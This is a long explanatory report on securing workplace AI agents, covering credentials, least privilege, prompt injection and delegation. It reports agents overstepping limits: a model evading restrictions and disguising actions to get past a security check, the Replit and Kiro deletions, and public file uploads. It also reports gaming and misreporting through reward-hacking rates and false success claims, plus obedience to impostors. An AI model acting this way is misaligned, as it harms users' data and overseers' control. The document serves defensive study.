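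An agent's work becomes harder to trace when it crosses several systems. According to 1Password, which sells password management, one agent's work can appear under a user's name in one log, a service account in another and a token in a third. Each entry looks valid by itself, but nothing connects it to the original request. Fotis Chantzis, who leads agent security at OpenAI, told 1Password that "without attribution, we lose governance."

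A system can avoid much of this by recording both the person and the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends creating a token for each task, tied to the person who started the task and the agent running it. The agent's software then exchanges that token for narrower credentials, each limited to one system and one kind of action. The log could then show that the phishing agent locked the account while working on a case that a named analyst had opened.

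Even that entry wouldn't explain why the agent did it. If a planted instruction in an email prompted the lock, the log would still show an authorized agent working for an authorized analyst. An investigator would need the text the model received, which in this job is mostly other people's mail. OpenAI therefore advises companies to log the relevant context but minimize or redact the sensitive parts. A company that redacts too much may remove the evidence it needs.

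### How companies set up accounts now

Many agents get their access from whoever built them. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) describes data that Nudge Security, a monitoring company, collected from its customers. Employees build agents inside project trackers and sales software, often with their own credentials, so a sales manager's agent has the same access as the sales manager. Among organizations with at least one agent, the median number of agents was seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own settings to check. Nudge sells a product that finds such agents, and its customers may not be typical.

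Delegated permissions tend to outlast their purpose because they stay valid until someone revokes them. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens that companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems, where businesses keep customer records.

The always-on agents that large companies launched in 2026 combine the two kinds of access. Google lets businesses create permanent agent co-workers with their own email addresses, calendars and storage space, according to Rzeczpospolita. Colleagues can write to the agent as they would to a person, and its work is easier to tell apart from theirs. But if the company accepts outside mail at that address, strangers can easily attempt a prompt injection by emailing the agent.

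Microsoft's Autopilot has its own identity, but during set-up it reads what its user can open. Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own computer but works in the apps the user chooses to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). So a buyer still has to ask whose data an agent can reach, even if the agent has its own identity.

Vendors commonly promise that their agents respect existing permissions, meaning that an agent can't open a file its user couldn't. IT Brief UK reports that Google makes this promise about Gemini Enterprise, which works across Google's and Microsoft's office software, and OpenAI makes a similar one about apps that developers connect to its models. The agent may still be able to open everything its user can, which for most office workers is far more than any one task requires.

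Inside the company, OpenAI also runs persistent agents like OpenClaw, the software that deleted Yue's email. In a November 2026 account, OpenAI lists agent identity as one of five parts of its approach, along with trusted services that manage the agents, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), automatic review, and observability (records that let staff follow what an agent does). This combination fits the warning in OpenAI's August guide that no single layer of control can establish that an action is safe.

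### Short-lived credentials and least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that an account gets only the access its current work needs. Short-lived credentials apply this rule to how long access lasts. A password works until someone changes it, but a token can expire after an hour, so a thief who finds the token the next day can't use it.

Meta's Muse pays with single-use card numbers. The Insider's *OpenAI запустила ChatGPT Wallet* describes a similar service for Dots. Before each purchase, the user checks the goods, the total and the card, then confirms with a face scan or fingerprint. The payment system then issues a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so the agent never gets the real card details.

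Developers also try to keep credentials away from the model. The orchestrator can attach a token after the model has written its request, so the token never enters the context window and an attacker can't trick the model into repeating it. OpenAI's kit for building agents keeps credentials outside the environment that runs code written by the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). In IT Brew's *New partnership between 1Password and OpenAI provides access tools, privacy*, 1Password describes supplying credentials to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, only with the user's permission and through a file held only in the computer's working memory.

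These measures protect credentials from theft, but they do much less against an agent that someone has misled, because the agent still has working access until the task ends. OpenAI warns that ending a task might not cancel a token that another service already holds, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so the security team has to end the task and also revoke the credentials.

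Least privilege is easy to apply to the phishing agent, which has only a few duties. It matters more for an agent than for ordinary software with the same account. Auth0, an identity company owned by Okta, points out that a service account, which programs use, is safe partly because the code using it is fixed. A backup program does the same thing every night, so a permission it doesn't need mostly goes unused. An agent chooses its steps in response to text that may come from an attacker, so it might use any permission it has. Auth0 sells a remedy for this problem, but its argument follows from how the agent loop works.

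The rule is hard to apply to broad roles. Suppose an agent with a security analyst's job needs ten systems and handles 100 cases in a 30-day month, and each case needs two of the systems for an hour. If the agent's account always has access to all ten, it has 7,200 system-hours of access a month, of which the work uses 200, or less than 3%. If the team instead issues credentials for each case, a prompt injection that succeeds during a case can reach two systems instead of ten.

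Often nobody knows at the start of an investigation what access an agent will need, because each answer determines what to check next. The agent can ask for more access as it works, but limiting its access achieves little if software grants every request. If an analyst has to approve each one, an agent working at night may have to wait until morning. The team could let software grant read access and have a person approve changes. That seems a sensible compromise, although the agent could still read a lot of confidential material, and nobody can undo a leak.

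Permissions also can't fully describe a job. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay this vendor, and the amount is within its limit, so it could renew the subscription to keep the invoices moving. But renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably ask someone, and conventional software would stop because no rule covers the case. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for any new commitment. Similarly, the security agent's permission to lock accounts doesn't settle whether it should lock the finance director's account on payroll day.

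An agent's permissions can also grow without anyone deciding that they should. After an update, a connection that could only read another service's data may be able to change it. OpenAI advises companies to block new abilities until someone has reviewed them.

### The same injection in two agents

A prompt injection in a reported email could make the phishing agent miss one attack, but the same email could do much more harm through an agent with access to an employee's mail, files and browser. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which summarizes new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker, and Email-Bot has the permissions to do this. Even if the same model ran both agents and was equally easy to fool in each, the agent with the employee's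 access would be more dangerous because it can read valuable information and send it out.

Meta's rule addresses this combination. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that it can't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

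An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should find another equally reliable check. Meta credits the programmer Simon Willison, who described an earlier version of the idea as the "lethal trifecta". *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) similarly calls agents like OpenClaw insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action and privileged access in one loop.

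For a security agent, each way of following the rule takes away something that the team wanted.

| What the team removes | How | What the agent can no longer do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted input | The agent reads only mail from known senders | Examine phishing emails, which mostly come from strangers |
| Private data | It works without access to mailboxes or login records | Find out who else got the email, or what the attacker opened |
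| Unsupervised action | An analyst approves every message and change | Lock an account at 3:12 while the analysts are asleep |

Removing the first makes the agent useless, and removing the second leaves little more than a tool for testing links, so the team would probably choose approval. Meta admits that approval may be disruptive or ineffective for an agent that works in the background, the kind vendors sell as an AI employee. It also says that users may confirm a warning without reading it. In some jobs, an agent can change its permissions partway through. It might research on the open web, then lose the ability to communicate with the outside before it opens internal systems.

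Taken literally, the rule also applies to the phishing agent, which reads attackers' emails, has access to private mail and security data, and changes something when it closes an alert. Requiring approval for each closed alert would remove most of the time savings in Bono's trial. But Meta wrote the rule to prevent the most serious consequences of an injection, and a wrongly closed alert is much less serious than a stolen inbox, so an exception seems reasonable. OpenAI's guide has a useful test for such exceptions, based on an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else has to make a decision. This is a missed phishing campaign for the phishing agent and the loss of everything in the inbox for Email-Bot.

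Persistent memory weakens the rule in another way. Meta applies the limit to a single session and treats a new session with an empty context window as a fresh start, but an agent with persistent memory carries notes from one session to the next. It might read strangers' mail on Monday, write a note that an attacker has influenced, and consult that note on Tuesday while it works with payroll files. Neither session breaks the rule, but together they combine all three properties. A team that relies on separate sessions should therefore treat the agent's own notes as untrusted input whenever outsiders could have influenced them.

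### Whose orders an agent follows

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenClaw agents that combined nearly everything Meta advises against. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had persistent memory and email, and they took part in Discord group chats. Each could run any command on its own virtual machine and rewrite its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, the person with authority over it. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

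*Agents of Chaos* reports 11 main cases, although one mostly describes useful cooperation, in which one agent taught another to download research papers. It also reports five cases in which the agents resisted.

Many of the failures happened because agents took orders from the wrong people. Two agents ran commands and handled files for a researcher who wasn't their owner. Another gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. An agent managing its owner's inbox refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when the same person asked for the emails themselves, it sent them in full, including the number and bank details.

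Impersonation also worked in some cases. When a researcher adopted the owner's display name in an existing channel, the agent checked the underlying user ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private conversation, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt, it accepted the name, then deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the impostor administrative access.

In one failure, a researcher who wasn't the owner asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after asking for confirmation, it took the disproportionate step of wiping its own email set-up. It reported success, but the owner found the message still in the online mailbox.

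Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. They link four of the cases directly to this weakness. At least three others also depended on orders from someone without the authority to give them, including one in which an agent emailed a false accusation to all its contacts because an impostor told it to.

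The agents did much better against requests that looked like attacks. One rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in images, along with more than a dozen variations on fake administrator commands. Agents also refused to forge the sender of an email or to alter stored messages directly. One agent warned another that a researcher was trying the same suspicious request on both of them. Two agents dismissed an email claiming that their owner's accounts had been hijacked, although they checked the claim through the same account that had supposedly been hijacked. The models seem to have learned what an attack looks like, which helps little when someone without authority makes an ordinary request.

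The study can't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for examples and didn't document every attempt that failed. The agents also had far more freedom than a careful company would allow, and newer models might refuse more often. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study is weaker evidence about agents that work unattended.

Better permissions could have prevented some of the harm without a better model. The agent that disclosed the Social Security number had access to its owner's inbox and could use that access for anyone who asked. If the mail system had applied the requester's permissions instead, it would have blocked the agent's access, whatever the agent decided. This is delegated access, except that the rights come from the person asking rather than the person who set up the agent. It would suit an AI employee that takes requests from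 a whole department.

It wouldn't have stopped the impostor, because the system first has to identify who is asking. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent its owner's permanent Discord ID, which would help on Discord but not over email.

Standards for agent identity and permissions are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and, as Shapira and colleagues note, made agent identity, authorization and security priority areas. OpenAI's August guide cites a proposal on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do, but it is an individual draft with no official status, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. According to Axios, Clinton was already hoping in April 2025 for a new type of account designed for virtual employees.

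A standard could let a mail system verify which agent is making a request and for whom. Shapira and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because models still can't reliably tell instructions from data. An agent with verified credentials could open a message from a verified colleague and follow an attacker's instructions quoted in it.

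## Agents that start work themselves and run for days

The phishing agent starts work only when an employee reports an email. Without a report, it does nothing, even if an attacker is reading the finance director's mail. Vendors sell always-on agents partly to address this, since an agent that starts its own work can find problems that nobody has noticed.

### What starts the work

A language model produces text only in response to text from the orchestrator. When an agent seems to act unprompted, another program has prompted it, usually in one of four ways.

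| What starts the agent | How it works | Example in a security team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule | A timer sends a fixed request at a set time | Summarize the night's reports at 7 a.m. |
| Trigger | Another system alerts the agent when something happens | An employee reports an email |
| Regular check | A timer repeatedly asks the agent whether anything needs doing | Look through new logins every 30 minutes |
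| Standing goal | The agent breaks a lasting goal into tasks and works through them | "Keep the company safe from phishing" |

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, which don't cover standing goals, can run once, repeat on a schedule, respond to an event or watch for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

Schedules and triggers add little autonomy, because the person who sets one up usually chooses the task too. When the model is run regularly to check for work, it decides whether there is anything to do, and with a standing goal it also works out what to do. The orchestrator can store the goal and a task list and pass both to the model at the start of each run. The model can then tick off tasks, add new ones and choose when to run next.

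An agent can drift from what people wanted through the tasks it adds to its list. An analyst who asks an agent to keep the company safe from phishing probably expects it to look for new web domains that resemble the company's. The agent might also add "warn all staff about fake mailbox notices" or "block mail from new domains". Both follow from the goal, but the analyst hasn't approved either, and blocking new domains could stop a new customer's first order.

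An agent also has to recognize when no action is needed. If it checks for work every 30 minutes, it makes 48 checks a day, and most of them should end without any action. Agents can also fail to act when they should. In the simulated weeks that Jin and colleagues ran, some agents slept through the events they were supposed to catch.

### How OpenAI's Dots work

OpenAI's Dots can start work in all of these ways. OpenAI launched them for its more expensive plans in September 2026 and extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). A Dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it can keep working when its user is offline. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps and often passes parts of a job to other agents. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*, users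 only need to set goals and boundaries, and the Dot works out the next steps.

Dots have less freedom when they work without a request. In what OpenAI calls proactive research, a Dot looks through connected apps for useful information before anyone asks. According to help pages quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a Dot in this mode can only read information and save private notes. The research tools can't send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser, and the user can't lift these limits.

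For everything else, users can write Custom Rules that state which actions a Dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. A separate model, auto-review, also checks actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information. OpenAI tests whether this model catches unapproved actions such as deleting data, spending money and misusing credentials. Users must always do some sensitive jobs themselves, such as changing a password, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*.

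Tom's Guide also describes how this worked for one early tester. Without being asked, the Dot noticed that he had forgotten to send an invoice and prepared it, but it waited for his approval before sending it to the publication that owed him money.

A security team could use the same arrangement to search for threats overnight. The agent would read login records and, if it found a stolen account, have a request to lock it ready for the analysts in the morning. The attacker would still have access to the account until then.

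Despite the read-only limit, a stranger's message can influence the Dot's notes, which the Dot may use later when it can act. Search Engine Journal reported that, as of 30 September, users couldn't view or edit a Dot's individual memories. Disconnecting an app stopped new access but didn't erase what the Dot had already saved from it. The only way to remove a bad note was to reset the Dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks.

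### What OpenAI's testing found

OpenAI tested Dots before the launch and published the results in an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the prompt injection test, a Dot received 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs. A third of the emails came from an automated attacker trying to make the Dot leak data, forward mail or divert payments, and none of the attacks succeeded. With 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per run. Human testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI then tightened the rules on when a Dot must ask. OpenAI acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain, but says that exploiting them typically takes a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

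The most relevant tests for an AI employee measured whether Dots kept track of what they were allowed to do. In one, something changed partway through a task, such as the user withdrawing a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. The four they got wrong involved somewhat unclear boundaries.

Unclear boundaries caused more trouble when OpenAI gave Dots a series of related tasks in the same workspace. What the Dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user mentioning it, so the Dot had to infer the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe breaches. Moderate scope violations, meaning actions that went beyond the task without serious consequences, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. Examples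 were carrying information from one task into an unrelated one and editing a shared document.

More tasks give more opportunities for a mistake, but if each task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to only about 14%. The risk per task therefore seems to have grown, perhaps because the Dot had more old permissions and information to confuse with the current ones. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so chance could explain part of the difference. An agent in a security team could easily make this kind of mistake, for example by treating the finance director's mailbox as available because an analyst let it open the mailbox for an earlier investigation.

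Giving the model more time did not have the same effect. In another test, OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around a warning or an access restriction. It did so in 17.2% of runs with a simulated time limit of four minutes, and in 15.0% with a limit of one year. Because the clock was simulated and the model used little of the longer limit, the test can't show what happens over months of real work. Still, the results suggest the length of a run matters less than how many tasks, permissions and obstacles it contains.

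### Why persistence changes the risk

A single-task agent that meets an obstacle usually stops or hands the case to an analyst, while a persistent agent keeps trying. Much of its value comes from this, just as a good analyst who can't get a login record from one system will look for it in another. But each new attempt involves choosing a method, and the person who assigned the task approved the goal, not every method of reaching it. An agent can also lose its instructions during a long run, for example when its context is compacted.

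OpenAI described a case of this problem in detail in July 2026, based on staff use of an unreleased model designed to work for very long periods. The model was trying to improve the training of a small language model for a public contest, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on the public website GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour getting past restrictions that should have kept it from reaching GitHub.

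OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a competitor's model. The harm was small because the secret was only a better training method, but the case shows that reversing an action helps little once information is public.

Earlier models had tried the same contest and never published anything, because they gave up on publishing when the restrictions blocked them. They may have been no more willing than the later model to follow the instruction. A company that judged its safeguards by those earlier models would have learned only that the safeguards could stop a less persistent model.

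In another case, the model tried to access other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to avoid the check. OpenAI points out that each step could look acceptable by itself, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

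OpenAI paused staff access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, gave users a better view of its work, and added trajectory monitoring, which judges the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no harm only because it timed out, so OpenAI's severity rating seems too low. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

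### Workplace cases of overreach

The long-running model had to get past a restriction, but agents have done more damage in ordinary workplaces without needing to.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It then deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent could do this because it worked directly on that database. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

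In the second case, reported by the Financial Times in February 2026, Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to track their cloud costs. Amazon blamed user error, not AI, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected and Kiro normally asks before acting. The permissions made the deletion possible, but the agent also picked a drastic fix that an engineer would probably have questioned. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

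OpenAI disclosed a milder case in September 2026, one of six incidents described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. It had told a group of agents working together to use only local files. When one needed to pass a workbook to the others, the agents uploaded it to a public file-hosting service. Here too, the instruction was the only safeguard, since the agents evidently had internet access. OpenAI now lets any employee report a suspected incident, and publishes straightforward cases within six business days. It also states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It made that change after a much more serious incident in July, when models under evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

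In another of the six incidents, an unreleased model wrote 27 summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore the developer's messages. This matters for agents that run for days because the model would read those instructions again after compaction, without an outsider having to plant them.

In the Replit, workbook and Summer Yue email cases, the agent had received a clear instruction and had the technical means to do the damage. Separating the live database or cutting the internet connection would have prevented the harm regardless of why the agent acted.

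### How often agents break rules

Measured rates of this behavior vary widely with the model and the test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched a public tracker of its results on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, although it also does private testing for AI companies (Gray Swan, 2026).

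An agent in a job would repeatedly have such opportunities to cheat. If it had one a day for 250 working days, it would cheat about twice a year at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, 10 times at Claude Opus 5.5's and 157 times at Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities than the scenarios, which give the agent a chance to cheat. But Gray Swan argues that agents get such chances many times a day, so the rate should be very close to zero, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

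Other tests have found very different cheating rates. On CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Grok scored 78%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on chains of tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates between 0% and 13.9%. Buyers can use these tests to compare models, but shouldn't treat any of the figures as the rate to expect at work.

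Two studies come closer to real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitors and of agents misreporting success, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to replay 54,218 tasks from its own staff. In 0.063% of them, a monitor flagged behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The rate was about twice as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

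The thirtyfold gap between the two studies doesn't measure how much safer GPT-6 Astra is, because they used different models, users and definitions of "severe", and OpenAI's replay covered only the last turn of each conversation. The rate a study reports depends at least as much on which behavior it counts as on which model it tests. OpenAI's monitor also flagged milder misbehavior, such as overstating confidence or success, in 13.6% of the tasks.

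### Misunderstanding, overreach and rule-breaking

An agent that does something it shouldn't may have misunderstood the request, interpreted it too broadly, or broken a rule it had correctly identified. A team needs to know which, because each problem needs a different fix.

| Kind of failure | What happened | Example for the security agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misunderstanding | The agent lacked the rule or misread the request | It contacts the employee because compaction removed the instruction not to |
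| Overreach | Nobody had ruled the action out, but nobody had approved it either | It resets passwords for a whole department after one theft |
| Deliberate rule-breaking | The agent's reasoning mentions the rule, and it acts against it | It notes that it must not open the director's mailbox, then does so by another route |

Clearer instructions can fix much of the first kind and some of the second, but they do little when an agent already has the rule and ignores it.

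Overreach is probably the most common of the three in OpenAI's data. OpenAI attributes misbehavior in coding mostly to overeagerness and to models assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. In one replayed task, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge code once it met certain conditions. The model gave the helper every available permission in three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. Nobody had forbidden this, but it is worrying because the extra access would have lasted as long as the helper ran.

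Researchers can test for overreach by stating the rule and checking whether the behavior stops. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this with GPT-6 Astra in simulated security tests that the model struggled to solve. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Most of the attacks therefore depended on gaps in the instructions, though the two that occurred under the more explicit rule suggest a small amount of deliberate rule-breaking.

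However, in a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, the model's reasoning discussed what was in scope every time. The model also often considered that the test might be simulated, which it was, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model would have attacked real targets.

The best evidence that an agent broke a rule deliberately is a written record of it acknowledging the rule and then evading it. OpenAI's long-running model wrote that it was avoiding the security check. Some agents in the coding study reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived. Because METR looks for clear cases, this share doesn't show how often overreach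 in general comes with deception.

One incident can combine several kinds of failure. When the long-running model followed the contest's instructions over OpenAI's, it may have misjudged which had priority. But it also spent an hour trying to get past the restrictions, which is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

The written record is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its visible reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. An agent's explanation after the fact is even less reliable. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with the cause. NIST searched transcripts of agent tests for cheating and had people confirm each successful case it reported, but warned that it could have missed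 some.

Low scores on newer models leave a similar doubt. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, said he wasn't encouraged to see specific bad behaviors fall from a high rate to about zero in one generation, Transformer reported. He suspects that OpenAI fixed particular problems without removing their underlying cause. OpenAI's best reply is that it wrote some of the tests after it finished training the model, so the model can't have learned those tests specifically. On one of them, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around warnings in 19% of runs, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a security team would still have to assume that its agent will sometimes try to get around a refusal.

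## Who gives an agent its role and who answers for its actions

A security team can list its phishing agent in the staff directory as a junior analyst without changing anything about the model. Colleagues will then start sending it requests, and some may expect it to answer for its mistakes, which it can't do.

### What a role adds to a task list

The phishing agent has a single task, but an analyst on the same team has a role with ongoing duties. Several colleagues can ask the analyst for help, and the analyst decides what to do first. The analyst can close a false alarm alone but needs a manager's approval to shut down the mail server.

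The order in which an agent does its tasks can matter a great deal. Suppose that at 9 a.m. it has 40 unread reports, a strange login to the finance director's account, and a request from the legal department for a summary of an old case. If it starts with the reports because they arrived first, an attacker may get another hour in the director's mailbox. The agent would have done every task correctly and broken no rule, so nobody checking its finished work would see that it should have investigated the login first.

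*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent in a finance department. The agent appears on the team's workflow chart and has a job title, a job description and monthly performance reviews. Colleagues reach it through a shared inbox. It matches invoices to purchase orders, asks for missing documents and schedules routine invoices for payment, but only a human manager can release the money. Wiles and colleagues point out that an "AI employee" like this often runs on the same technology as an agent that one person operates. The organization creates the role by giving the agent standing tasks, access to data and some authority, and it can remove the role without changing the model.

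### Personal and shared agents

A personal agent, such as one of OpenAI's Dots, acts on behalf of one person, who sets its goal, shares their access with it and sees the result. If a Dot prepares an invoice for the wrong amount, its user has the information to notice the error and a reason to care.

The workspace agents that OpenAI introduced in April 2026 serve teams. One employee creates an agent by describing a job, and colleagues can then use it in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's accounting team built one that prepares parts of the monthly closing of the books. Another agent checks employees' software requests against company policy, recommends a next step and files a ticket with the IT department. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes the shift from individual to team use as a move from "single-player" to something like a multiplayer game, in which a team of people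 sets the strategy and the agent carries out the work.

With a shared agent, several people do what the user of a personal agent does alone. The builder chooses the agent's tools and data and decides which steps need approval. Administrators control who may build, use and share agents, and they can inspect an agent's settings and past runs or suspend it. Colleagues send the requests. A mistake may harm someone outside these groups, such as an employee who never gets the software they need.

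This weakens some ordinary controls. OpenAI lets a builder require approval before the agent sends an email or edits a spreadsheet, but that is a poor check if the approver is a trainee who happened to make the request. One user's corrections can also affect other users. If one analyst tells a shared phishing agent to stop flagging a recruitment agency's messages, the agent may also stop flagging them for a colleague who is investigating that agency.

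*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a right to act that expires after a set time and that the owner can revoke early. A shared agent may receive dozens of delegations a week from different colleagues, but it still needs one owner whose duty is to notice its errors.

### What a delegation should specify

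*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, argues that delegating a job means transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting the job into tasks. It recommends that before handing work to an agent, a person specify the agent's role and boundaries, the resources it may use, how freely it may set its own sub-goals, how often it reports, and what evidence shows that it can do the work. Both sides should also agree on monitoring before the work starts.

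A security team could turn this into five entries. The table compares the phishing agent's present job with a possible junior analyst role.

| What to specify | Sorting phishing reports | Junior security analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Judge each reported email correctly | Find stolen accounts and limit the damage, then deal with reported emails |
| Limits | Reported emails only | No contact with the employee concerned, and no access to mailboxes outside the case |
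| Authority | Close false alarms | Close false alarms and lock ordinary accounts, but only prepare a lock on an executive's account |
| Checks | Analysts recheck a sample of closed reports | An analyst compares findings with the login records, and reviews each week what the agent left undone |
| When to hand back | The evidence conflicts | Two colleagues give conflicting orders, the case needs access the agent lacks, or four hours pass without progress |

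The phishing column is short. The analyst column is longer but still omits most of what a human analyst would learn in the first month. An agent can also comply with every entry and still disappoint the person who wrote them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) therefore studies whether agents use their authority as users expect, whereas earlier research mostly examined how much authority users give them.

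Tomašev and colleagues would delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If nobody can, the person or agent delegating it should keep dividing the task until each piece is checkable. This works well for much of an investigation, where, for example, the mail system's records show whether the attacker created a rule that forwards mail. But no test can confirm that the agent set the right priorities, such as looking at the director's login before the legal department's request, and dividing the question doesn't help. So the method covers the tasks inside a role better than the judgment that distinguishes a role from a list of tasks.

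They also recommend handling failures according to whether anyone can undo them. If a search for similar emails fails, the system can assign it again. If an irreversible and important step goes wrong, the agent should stop or call a person. They accept that the whole procedure is too much overhead for short, low-risk tasks. The framework is a proposal, and parts of it, such as markets where agents bid for work under automated contracts, are far from how companies use agents today. Its list of things to settle in advance is useful without those parts.

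### When agents direct other agents

An agent with a role will often pass part of its work to other agents. Anthropic writes that in its own research system, sub-agents work in parallel, each with its own context window, and condense their findings for a lead agent. This saves time and keeps any one context window from filling up. But a sub-agent starts with only what the lead agent passes on, and the lead agent gets back only a summary, so the instructions matter a great deal. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* highlights Anthropic's warning that sub-agents without detailed task descriptions can duplicate work or leave gaps.

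Suppose an analyst asks the security agent to find out what an attacker did with an employee's stolen password, and tells it not to contact the employee. The agent gives one sub-agent the login records and another the mailbox. The second finds messages in Portuguese and starts a third agent to translate them. The third agent finds a phrase unclear and emails the employee to ask what it means. No agent had passed on the analyst's rule, because it seemed unrelated to translation.

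Narrower permissions could have prevented this. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent should pass on only the part of its authority that the sub-task needs. The translator could then read a few messages but not send any. They would also limit which permissions an agent may grant at all, since an agent can be good at its own work but bad at judging whether another agent is trustworthy.

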